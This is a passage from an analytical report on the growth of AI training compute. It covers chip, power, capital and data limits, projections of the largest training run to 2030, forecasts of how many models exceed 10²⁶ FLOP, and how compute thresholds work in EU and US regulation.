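These are the database's three error bands, and only the two widest are compatible with growth of 5 times a year. The hardware makes that rate even less likely. 100,000 Blackwell GPUs would have needed nearly a year to reach 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, even with 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation. Growth of 4 times a year is entirely possible, because it requires twice the estimated compute, which a four-month run in 8-bit arithmetic would have provided.

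Errors that change over time would distort the fitted growth rate more. Epoch AI could count operations for most older models but has had to use less direct methods for many recent ones. If those methods tend to overestimate or underestimate compute, the fitted growth rate will be too high or too low, and adding more models to the list won't correct it.

Missing models are a bigger worry, because the notable models without a compute figure include many of the newest leading ones. Adding the missing figures could only raise the record, so growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3 to the largest known model is a minimum if Astra's own estimate is right. Adding them could raise or lower the growth rate for all notable models, because many of the missing models are small.

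An undisclosed training run could plausibly have put the record back on the line of 4 times a year, which would take 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Google DeepMind could have performed that much computation in under four months with a third of the chips it was estimated to have at the end of 2025, assuming 16-bit precision and 35 per cent utilisation. Reaching the line of 5 times a year in secret would have been much harder. On the same assumptions, the 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP required would have occupied all the chips of OpenAI, the largest user among the developers, for nearly five months.

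## Projecting the largest training run from chips, money and time

To explain why growth in training compute should continue or stop, which a line fitted to past runs can't do, a forecaster has to look at the quantities in the hardware formula. These are the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Compute is the product of the four, so their growth factors multiply. If the number of chips grows 1.7 times a year, their speed 1.4 times and the length of the run 1.5 times, while utilisation stays constant, compute grows 1.7 × 1.4 × 1.5 = 3.6 times a year. The number of chips is in turn the chip budget divided by the price per chip. Each of these quantities has its own limit, and some are close to it.

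### Where growth since 2018 came from

Epoch AI fitted a separate growth rate to each factor, using models that were among the ten largest when they came out. A factor's share of the total is the logarithm of its growth rate divided by the sum of the three logarithms. The last column gives the share's range when one factor moves to either end of its interval and the other two stay at their medians.

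| Factor | Growth per year since 2018 | 80% interval | Share of growth | Range of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% | 35 to 46% |
| Length of the run | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% | 27 to 38% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% | 24 to 29% |

The three rates multiply to 3.6, but the training compute of the same group grew 4.2 times a year. The figures differ because some models lack a chip count and others lack a duration. For models with all three figures, the product of the three grew 4.3 times a year. Utilisation may also have risen by about 1.1 times a year, but Epoch AI left it out because only 22 models have a figure for it. If the analysis covers the five largest models instead of the ten largest, the number of chips accounts for 48 per cent of growth.

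The sources of growth in training compute have changed since GPT-4. By the earlier estimates, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on 4 times as many chips as GPT-4, each 8 times as fast, for 1.3 times as long. By the same logarithmic method, faster chips account for 56 per cent of the increase, more chips for 37 per cent and longer training for 7 per cent. The share for longer training is the least reliable, because the 124-day length of Astra's run is derived from its compute estimate. But even a six-month run would raise that share only to about 16 per cent.

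### How long a run can last

Epoch AI estimates that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020 (90 per cent interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 models. This can't continue for long, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and the developer starts t years earlier with the chips and methods available then. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, starting t years earlier slows the work by a factor of e^(−gt). The useful work done by the deadline is proportional to

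t × e^(−gt)

which is highest when t = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. So g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 per cent interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the rate of improvement in methods is so uncertain. On the 1.4-fold trend, runs reach the limit in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

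Training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year. If that budget growth also counted as a reason to delay a run, adding it to g would cut the best run length to only 4.5 months. Epoch AI leaves out budget growth because developers can add newly bought chips in the middle of a run.

Extending a run all the way to the 8.6-month limit gains little. Under the formula, a four-month run achieves 80 per cent of the maximum useful work and a six-month run achieves 94 per cent. Extending a run from four months to 8.6 on the same number of chips more than doubles its FLOP but adds only about a quarter to the useful work. A company with competitors and customers waiting for the model might well stop earlier.

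The length of Astra's training run is uncertain. The trend implies about seven months for a model released in September 2026. *GPT 6* gives rough dates of January for the start of training and July for the end of pre-training, or about six months. To reach only 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that time, the chips would have run at 24 per cent utilisation instead of 35. Depending on which length is right, longer runs can raise the record by another factor of 1.4 to 2.1 before they reach 8.6 months, after which run length adds no further growth.

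### Chips and their price

Faster chips usually cost more, so speed per chip is a poor guide to what a budget can buy. Average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, after inflation, according to Epoch AI. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. Multiplying 1.49 by the 3.5-fold annual growth in training costs gives 5.2, close to the 5-fold annual growth in compute that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models. About three quarters of that growth, on a logarithmic scale, came from higher spending.

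Prices differ a great deal between manufacturers. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips:

| Chip | H100-equivalents per chip | Price per chip | Price per H100-equivalent | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | $12,000 | $38,000 | 1,270 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 700 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.67 | $4,000 | $5,900 | 740 |
| Google TPU v6e | 0.93 | about $4,100 | $4,400 | 410 |

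Google and Amazon design their own chips, so they probably avoid most of the profit that Nvidia earns on each sale. The prices leave out servers, networking and buildings, and including them narrows the cost gap. A developer with access to such chips can still afford a larger run on the same budget, but it gets that advantage only once, when it switches.

Chip supply also sets a limit. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. There are signs of further slowing, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and Nvidia had not booked any sales of Rubin, its next generation of chips, by July.

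The total stock of computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, faster than sales. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the stock's growth. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock's growth will slow towards that rate. The stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which buyers added some 13 million that year. They would add 33 million in 2026, bringing the stock to 53 million, 2.7 times the year before. It would then grow 2.6 times in 2027 and 2.5 times in 2028. In that case, extending the 3.3-fold rate to the end of 2029 would overestimate the stock by a factor of nearly 3.

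### Power and building time

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the chips sold by then at about 15 million H100-equivalents, which would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. The size of the largest sites matters more for a single run than this total, because chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing power at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for electrical power has grown 2.3-fold a year, doubling every 10 months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from chips that do more computation per watt.

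Sites do not currently limit the size of the largest training run. Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines that unit by peak 8-bit speed, but one unit is also close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit training. At 35 per cent utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 120 days, nearly six times Astra's training compute.

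Data center sites could limit the growth of the largest training run later. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so most of the sites for runs before late 2028 are already under construction. The largest one planned is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Starting from Colossus 2's capacity and doubling every seven months would give 6 million by then. An undisclosed site or a quick expansion could close that gap. Developers can also spread a run over several sites if the links between them are fast enough.

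### Capital

According to Epoch AI, companies' spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Multiplying that growth by the yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, which matches the observed growth in new capacity. So the supply of chips has been growing about as fast as these companies' budgets.

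They can't fund growth at this pace from their own earnings for long. Capital spending already takes most of their operating profits, according to Epoch AI, so they would need to borrow, find new investors or earn much more revenue. Faster growth looks even harder. For the world's stock to keep growing 4 times a year, spending would have to rise by a factor of 4/1.49 = 2.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster.

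If spending stopped rising, compute would still grow. The capacity added each year would increase by a factor of 1.49 annually as chips improve, and each year's chips would add to those already installed.

### Data

How soon data becomes a limit depends on how many tokens a developer uses per parameter. If r is that ratio, then N = D/r, and 6ND becomes

C = 6D²/r

The largest disclosed text dataset has 36 trillion tokens, and the largest public collections are about ten times that size before filtering. If D, the number of training tokens, is 360 trillion, then training compute C is 7.8 × 10²⁹/r FLOP, where r is the number of tokens per active parameter. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20, one pass over that text supports a run of 3.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 40 times Astra's compute. At DeepSeek-V3's ratio of 400, one pass supports a run of 1.9 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice Astra's compute.

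Because these figures depend on the square of D, discarding half the text as low quality cuts them to a quarter, while four passes over the text raise them by a factor of 16. Images, video and synthetic text raise them further. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to stop growth abruptly, but it would lead developers to train larger models with fewer tokens per parameter, which cost more to run. Reinforcement learning also needs tasks that software can score, and Epoch AI lists a shortage of these among the possible bottlenecks.

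### The ceiling on a developer's share

The largest developers have been adding chips faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only until they have most of them. Epoch AI gives an example in which the top two developers together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and grow 4 times a year while the total grows 3 times. Their share then rises by a third each year:

| Years from the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
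|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their share if the world's stock grows 3 times a year | 20% | 27% | 36% | 47% | 63% | 84% |
| Their share if it grows 2.5 times a year | 20% | 32% | 51% | 82% | | |

Epoch AI rounds the result to about 80 per cent within five years. The share would pass 100 per cent before the end of the sixth year, so by then the two developers' compute can grow no faster than the world's stock. The second row uses the slower growth in the world's stock implied by recent chip sales, and the two reach 80 per cent in three years. The starting share of 20 per cent is the top of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025, so the ceiling could start to limit their growth around the end of 2028.

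In 2026, compute spending at Anthropic and OpenAI was still growing faster than cloud companies' investment. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending has been growing by a factor of 4 a year and OpenAI's by a factor of 3, compared with 1.7 for the cloud companies' investment. Chip rental prices rose by about 30 per cent during the year, so the extra money buys less compute than the growth in spending suggests.

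A developer that reaches the ceiling can still make its largest run bigger by giving it a larger share of its chips. But that share and the length of a run also have limits. Over a long enough period, only the world's stock of computing power can keep growing, so the largest run can't grow faster than that stock.

### Pre-training, post-training and GPT-5

Developers also choose how to divide a training budget between pre-training and post-training. Each earlier generation of OpenAI's GPT models had used about 100 times the compute of the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke this pattern because OpenAI divided its budget differently, and it probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

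According to Epoch AI, most language models until about September 2024 used roughly 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. At that ratio, tripling post-training adds 2 per cent to the total, while tripling pre-training nearly triples it. The new methods behind reasoning models made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, they also let a developer cut pre-training tenfold and get the same performance. It gives the example of a model like GPT-4.5 with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. With the new methods, a developer could match that model's performance with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

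Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself mostly because it lacked time. Post-training at scale needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality data that takes time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI is unsure how much that mattered. The explanation fits what outsiders know, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it.

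Developers could not scale up post-training for long without greatly increasing total training compute. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would match it in eight months, and another tenfold increase would multiply total training compute by 5.5. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with far more compute than GPT-5, that the total would probably exceed GPT-4.5's as well, and that growth would return to its old trend, perhaps briefly.

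The prediction about GPT-6 was right, since Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far. The cluster sizes and durations that Epoch AI considered for GPT-4.5 imply about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 35 per cent utilisation, with a range of 1.1 to 5.0 × 10²⁶. Astra's estimated training compute is 4 times the central figure and nearly twice the top of the range.

Growth hasn't returned to trend yet. From GPT-4.5 to Astra, the compute used in OpenAI's largest training run grew about 2.5 times a year. Even if GPT-4.5's compute was at the bottom of its estimated range, the rate is 4.1 times a year, still below the trend of 5. Astra used 45 times GPT-4's compute, less than the 100 times that would have made a model GPT-5 under the old pattern.

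How much of Astra's compute went into reinforcement learning is not public, but the dates give a loose upper limit. According to 吕, OpenAI said that the 100,000 chips were for pre-training. *GPT 6* puts the end of pre-training in about July and lists a pause in reinforcement learning from 14 to 28 August, before the release on 3 September. That leaves at most about 50 days for reinforcement learning. By then the site in Abilene, Texas, had grown to about 510,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI had used all of it for 50 days at 35 per cent utilisation, reinforcement learning would have taken 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about four fifths of the estimate for the whole model. The true amount was probably much lower, since OpenAI had other uses for the site and generating answers uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. The dates are also rough, and some reinforcement learning may have started on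 unfinished versions of the model. Reinforcement learning could therefore have used anything from almost no compute to nearly as much as pre-training.

### Three projections to 2030

The limits can be combined by following the chips from the world's stock down to one run:

C = world's stock × developer's share × share given to the run × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds

The calculation for Astra starts from the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 11 per cent of them and used about 14 per cent of its share, or 250,000, for the run. At 35 per cent utilisation for 124 days, those chips perform 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

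The projections are for a model released in September 2030, four years after Astra, and trained on chips operating at the end of 2029. All three assume that:

- new capacity grows 2.5 times in 2026, and from 2027 it depends on how fast capital spending rises
- performance per dollar keeps improving 1.49 times a year
- the operating stock grows in step with cumulative sales, and companies retire no chips
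- utilisation stays at 35 per cent, with speeds measured at 16 bits
- a chip-hour costs $2 per H100-equivalent for Astra and falls in line with performance per dollar
- computing power per gigawatt, which was 0.92 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, improves by a third each year.

In the low projection, capital spending stops rising after 2026 and the leading developer behaves as OpenAI did with Astra. In the middle projection, spending growth halves to 35 per cent a year, the developer's share of the world's chips nearly doubles and training runs lengthen to six months. In the high projection, spending keeps growing at 70 per cent a year and everything else is close to its limit. One developer has 40 per cent of the world's chips, half of the 80 per cent that two might hold together.

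| | GPT-6 Astra | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in capital spending after 2026 | | none | 35% a year | 70% a year |
| World's operating stock (H100-equivalents) | 16 million | 230 million | 420 million | 690 million |
| Developer's share of the stock | 11% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of its chips given to the run | 14% | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Size of the run (H100-equivalents) | 250,000 | 3.6 million | 12 million | 83 million |
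| Length of the run | 124 days | 124 days | 180 days | 260 days |
| **Training compute (FLOP)** | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ | 6.5 × 10²⁸ | 6.5 × 10²⁹ |
| Growth per year from Astra | | 1.9 times | 2.9 times | 5.1 times |
| Cost of the chip time | $1.5 billion | $4 billion | $21 billion | $210 billion |
| Power | 0.3 GW | 1.3 GW | 4 GW | 29 GW |

Growth of 5 times a year until 2030 would thus require capital spending of about $5 trillion a year by 2029, a developer with two fifths of the world's chips, and a training run that uses nearly a third of that developer's chips for almost nine months. That run would use 15 times as much power as OpenAI's entire fleet did at the end of 2025, and cost about four times what OpenAI expects to spend on all its compute in 2026. None of this is impossible, but if any one input fell short, another would have to make up the difference.

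The low projection looks too low unless investment falters soon. Hyperion alone is due to have enough chips for a run of that size by January 2028, almost two years before they would be needed under that projection. I therefore think the middle projection is the most plausible of the three, and I expect the true figure to be within a factor of 5 of it.

Most of the tenfold gap between the middle and high projections comes from how chips are allocated. The world's stock of chips differs by a factor of only 1.7 between the two projections, while the developer's share of that stock and the share it gives to the run together differ by a factor of 4.2. Knowing how a few companies will divide their chips would therefore narrow the range more than better forecasts of chip production would.

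Two changes in how developers train could shift all three figures. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would double them with no change in hardware. More reinforcement learning would probably lower them, because the chips would spend more time generating text at low utilisation.

### Comparison with published forecasts

According to Epoch AI's dashboard, present trends are likely to continue through 2030. Growth of 5 times a year from Astra would give 5.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in September 2030, close to the high projection. But in a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI expected frontier developers either to slow down or to dominate the industry within a few years, which is hard to reconcile with those trends continuing. In a 2024 study, it estimated that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by 2030, three times the middle projection. That estimate is an upper limit, however, and the companies may prefer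 to use their chips for something else.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of rapid AI progress, also starts from chip production. It projects that the world's stock will grow 2.25 times a year to 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. Cumulative sales by then reach 103 million in the low projection, 120 million in the middle one and 137 million in the high one, so investment has so far run slightly ahead of that forecast. If the forecast's growth rate continued for two more years, the stock would reach about 510 million, against 520 million in the middle projection. *Compute Forecast* also projects that the largest two or three companies will have 15 to 20 per cent each, or up to 20 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI's internal plan for "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 would give it about that many, if it means 12 gigawatts.

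OpenAI's next large run will be an early test of these projections. PC Gamer reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke of 400,000 GPUs coming online after Astra. They equal a million H100s, the capacity Epoch AI expected the Abilene site to reach in November 2026. Huang did not say that all 400,000 would train a single model. If they did so for 124 days, they would perform 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, four times Astra's compute. The run would again use about 14 per cent of OpenAI's fleet if the fleet quadruples in 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years. A release in September 2027 would mean growth of 4 times a year, between the middle and high projections, while a release around the end of 2027 would match the middle projection.

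## Projecting how many models, and of which kinds, reach a given size

Regulators, power companies and chip makers need forecasts of the whole distribution of training runs. A regulator who applies rules above some level of training compute needs to know how many models will pass that level, as well as how big the largest will be. Power companies and chip makers have to plan for all the runs together, which use about five times as much compute as the largest run in the median scenario of Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

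### The distribution of compute across models

A few models use nearly all the training compute. The table sorts the notable models in Epoch AI's list by their size relative to the largest model of the same year:

| Size relative to the year's largest model | Models, 2024 | Share of compute, 2024 | Models, January–September 2025 | Share of compute, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least a tenth | 24 | 90% | 4 | 92% |
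| A hundredth to a tenth | 21 | 10% | 3 | 5% |
| A thousandth to a hundredth | 5 | 0.1% | 13 | 3% |
| Less than a thousandth | 4 | 0.003% | 2 | 0.005% |

In both 2024 and 2025, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about nine tenths of the recorded compute, but the number of these models fell from 24 to 4. The largest model's share of the compute rose from 9 per cent in 2024 to 41 per cent in 2025, when the largest was Grok 4. Some of the fall in number is due to large models that are missing from the count because their compute isn't known outside the companies that made them.

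*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, found a similar pattern in data from 2017 to 2023. If M is the compute of the year's largest model, then models of size m or smaller receive a share of the year's compute of about

(m/M)^k

with k between 0.9 and 1.1. At k = 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest get 90 per cent of the compute, and those in the next tenfold range get 9 per cent. The 2024 figures fit this well, although Kumar and Manning did not use that year in their fit.

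The pattern also implies how many models there are. Let T be the year's total training compute and s = M/T the largest model's share of it. At k = 1, models with sizes between m and m + dm receive T × dm/M of the compute. Each uses m, so there are T × dm/(M × m) of them. Adding these up over any tenfold range of sizes gives

number of models per tenfold range = (T/M) × ln 10 = 2.3/s

When the largest model has 9 per cent of the compute, the rule gives 25 models within a factor of ten of it, compared with 24 on the 2024 list. When the share is 41 per cent, the rule gives 6, compared with 4 on the 2025 list. The rule works less well for small models, partly because few of them qualify as notable.

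For a fixed threshold H below M, the number of models that pass it in a year is then

(2.3/s) × log₁₀(M/H)

If the largest run grows by a constant factor each year and s stays the same, this number rises by a constant amount each year. The running total therefore grows faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential.

### Epoch AI's projection

Epoch AI built its May 2025 forecast in five steps:

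1. It projected the largest run from the cost of the computing cluster, the speed each dollar buys and the length of the run. In the median scenario, speed per dollar grows 1.3 times a year, and runs start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13 per cent a year.
2. It fitted a trend line to notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model lay above or below the line. Rescaling these distances gave a distribution of model sizes as fractions of the largest run.
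3. It reshaped the top of that distribution to contain a chosen number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run, while keeping the total number the same.
4. It projected how many notable models developers would release each year. The median scenario extends the growth of 18 per cent a year since 2010.
5. It drew that many models at random from the distribution and counted those above each threshold.

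The forecast counts training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from it, count as one model. Three of the inputs differ between scenarios:

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run, 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
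| **Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027** | about 10 | about 30 | about 80 |
| **Models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030** | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI first assumed clusters of about $300 billion and $2 trillion for the median and aggressive scenarios. It lowered both because the training runs together would have needed too much electricity. Even after the cut, training would draw about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario and 700 in the aggressive one, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely.

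The projected number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP depends less on the cost of the largest cluster than on the total number of models and the shape of the distribution. By 2030, the largest run is far above 10²⁶ FLOP in every scenario, so making it ten times larger adds only one more tenfold range of models above the threshold. Changing the shape of the distribution, for example by using the one from 2017 instead of 2010, can change the count by up to a factor of two.

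Epoch AI also tested the method on past data. Its projections of the number of models released in 2024 were off by an average of 5 across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. These tests extended the compute trend directly, so they don't show whether Epoch AI can forecast investment.

### Kumar and Manning's forecast

Kumar and Manning worked down from the world's total AI compute to individual models. They assumed that this total grows about 4.1 times a year, which is an average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, with the lower given three times the weight. They allocated 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then drew the largest model's share of that training compute from a range of 5 to 50 per cent, divided the compute among size ranges that each span a factor of ten,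 and added models to each range until its compute ran out.

The two forecasts of the total number of notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP compare as follows:

| By the end of | Kumar and Manning, median | 90% interval | Epoch AI, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 | 3 to 11 | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 | 12 to 38 | about 30 |
| 2027 | 47 | 27 to 81 | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 | 45 to 148 | |
| 2029 | | | 235 |

Epoch AI's forecast and Kumar and Manning's agree fairly well for 2026, but this is weak confirmation because both draw on Epoch AI's database. They diverge later, partly because Epoch AI expects developers to release more models each year. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, the number of models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run stays at 14 to 16 a year. The middle of their range for the largest model's share of training compute is about 16 per cent, and 2.3/0.16 is about 14.

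Kumar and Manning's intervals contained all 24 of the past counts they checked, from 2020 to 2023. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on other years would be, because they had used the same years to set the model's inputs.

### The count in late 2026

The number of known models is far below both forecasts. Epoch AI's list has three notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP up to September 2025: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra makes four. Another Epoch AI list has a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which would make five.

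This count is a minimum, because many of the newest leading models have no compute estimate. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s for 100 days at 35 per cent utilisation and costs roughly $160 million at $2 per chip-hour. Each of the five largest developers had at least 600,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so any of them could have trained several such models.

The 2.3/s rule gives a rough idea of how many models are missing. With Grok 4 as the largest model of 2025 and Astra as the largest of 2026, it predicts about 9 models above 10²⁶ FLOP over the two years if the largest has 41 per cent of each year's compute, and about 24 if it has 16 per cent. The 41 per cent is probably too high, because including unlisted models would raise the total compute, so 9 is more likely to be too low than too high. The true count seems most likely to be between 10 and 20. That range is below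 both median forecasts, but most of it is within Kumar and Manning's interval.

There are good reasons to think the shortfall is real. The largest known training run grew only 1.9 times a year between Grok 3 and Astra, compared with 4.6 times a year in Epoch AI's median scenario. GPT-5 was probably a smaller run than GPT-4.5, and according to Transformer, Grok 4 did not seem markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

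The forecast for 10²⁵ FLOP was closer, at least until mid-2025. Kumar and Manning's median forecasts were 23 models for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025, and the halfway point between them is 34. Epoch AI counted 33 models in mid-2025 and named another 22 that might also have passed the threshold.

Counts of notable models are less complete further below the frontier. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* reports that developers released over 40 models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023, but the notable models that Kumar and Manning used include only 25 from that year. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models likely to be above 10²³ FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of the notable ones had a specific compute estimate. A regulator who uses a low threshold should therefore expect several times as many models as these forecasts give.

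### Projecting one class at a time

Neither forecast separates language models from video, biology or other models. Multiplying the total by each class's past share would give a poor estimate, because the shares change quickly and depend on the counting method. Of the 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP in mid-2025, 30 were language or multimodal models and three were video generators (OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3). Epoch AI found no image, audio, biology or game model of that size.

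A better approach is to project the class's largest run as a ratio to the largest run of any kind:

largest run in the class = r × largest run overall

The ratio r of a class's training compute to the frontier's can stay constant, rise or fall. Tying the class to the frontier keeps its projected compute from exceeding the frontier's. Multimodal models need a separate projection because they can come to be used for a class's tasks while the class's own largest training run stops growing.

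The following projection for video models is only an illustration. Meta's Movie Gen Video, presented in October 2024, was trained with 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/31 of the compute used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest training run known at the time. The table starts from that ratio and the middle projection from the previous section, and covers three cases. In the first, the gap stays at a factor of 31. In the second, it narrows steadily to a factor of 5 by 2030. In the third, developers stop building large separate video models and train multimodal ones on video instead, with video making up 5 per cent of the tokens, an invented figure.

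| Training compute (FLOP) | September 2026 | September 2028 | September 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run of any kind | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ | 6.5 × 10²⁸ |
| Largest video model, constant gap | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Largest video model, closing gap | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Absorption: largest separate video model | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
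| Absorption: video's part of the largest multimodal run | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁷ |

The largest video model passes 10²⁶ FLOP in the autumn of 2027 if the gap stays constant, and a few months earlier if it closes. If general models absorb video training, no separate video model ever reaches that size, but more compute goes into learning from video than with a constant gap. A database would then show many large video models if it counted each model under every domain, and none if it counted only separate video models.

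Estimating the number of models from these sizes requires a value of s for the class. If the largest video model used 40 per cent of all video training compute, there would be about 6 models per tenfold range of training compute. Developers would then release about 2 video models above 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 and 8 in 2030 if the gap stays constant, or 5 in 2028 and 12 in 2030 if it narrows. These numbers may well be too high, because few companies have trained video models near the top of the range.

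The starting gap is as uncertain as how it will change. The earlier recount of Movie Gen Video's compute reduces it from a factor of 31 to 16. Epoch AI's page on models above 10²⁵ FLOP describes Movie Gen as slightly under that threshold. That is six times the figure in Epoch's database and would make the gap only about 5. Keeping the gap constant at about 5 gives the same result for 2030 as closing it from 31.

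The same discrepancy weakens the case for including Sora and the two Veo models. Epoch AI places them above 10²⁵ FLOP because people preferred their videos to Movie Gen's and because OpenAI and Google had more compute. A slightly larger training run than Movie Gen's would have passed that threshold if Movie Gen was just below it, but the run would have had to be about six times as large if Movie Gen took 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

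### Compute thresholds in law

The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to general-purpose models whatever kind of data they handle, but whether a model counts as general-purpose depends partly on what it generates. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning considered it unclear whether image and video generators would qualify. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

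By that test, Movie Gen Video and Google's image generator Parti would qualify, while Stable Diffusion 3, at 5.0 × 10²² FLOP, would be too small. The protein model ESM3 used 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than Parti, but would not qualify because it generates proteins. ViT-22B and AlphaStar also exceed 10²³ FLOP but would not qualify, because ViT-22B classifies images and AlphaStar plays a game. In the illustration above, the largest video model would also pass the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk, unless multimodal models replace separate video models.

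The number of models also depends on how the law treats modified versions. Under the Commission's guidelines, as Epoch AI describes them, a modified model counts as distinct if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. Most fine-tuning would fall well short of it, though heavy reinforcement learning might not.

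One objection to a single threshold is that the same amount of compute can bring different dangers in different kinds of model. A video generator may use much of its training compute to learn fine visual detail, while a biology model might help someone design a pathogen after far less training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI accounted for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. ESM3 and xTrimoPGLM, a protein model that Epoch AI lists at 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP, are above the lower threshold but far below the EU's 10²⁵. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

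Defenders of a single threshold reply that compute is only a first filter. Kumar and Manning note that compute is easy to measure and rises with a model's abilities, so regulators can use it to decide which models to examine more closely. The AI Act also lets a developer argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate a model below it as posing one. But this defense is weaker for biology models than for video models, because a first filter helps little if regulators never examine models below the threshold.

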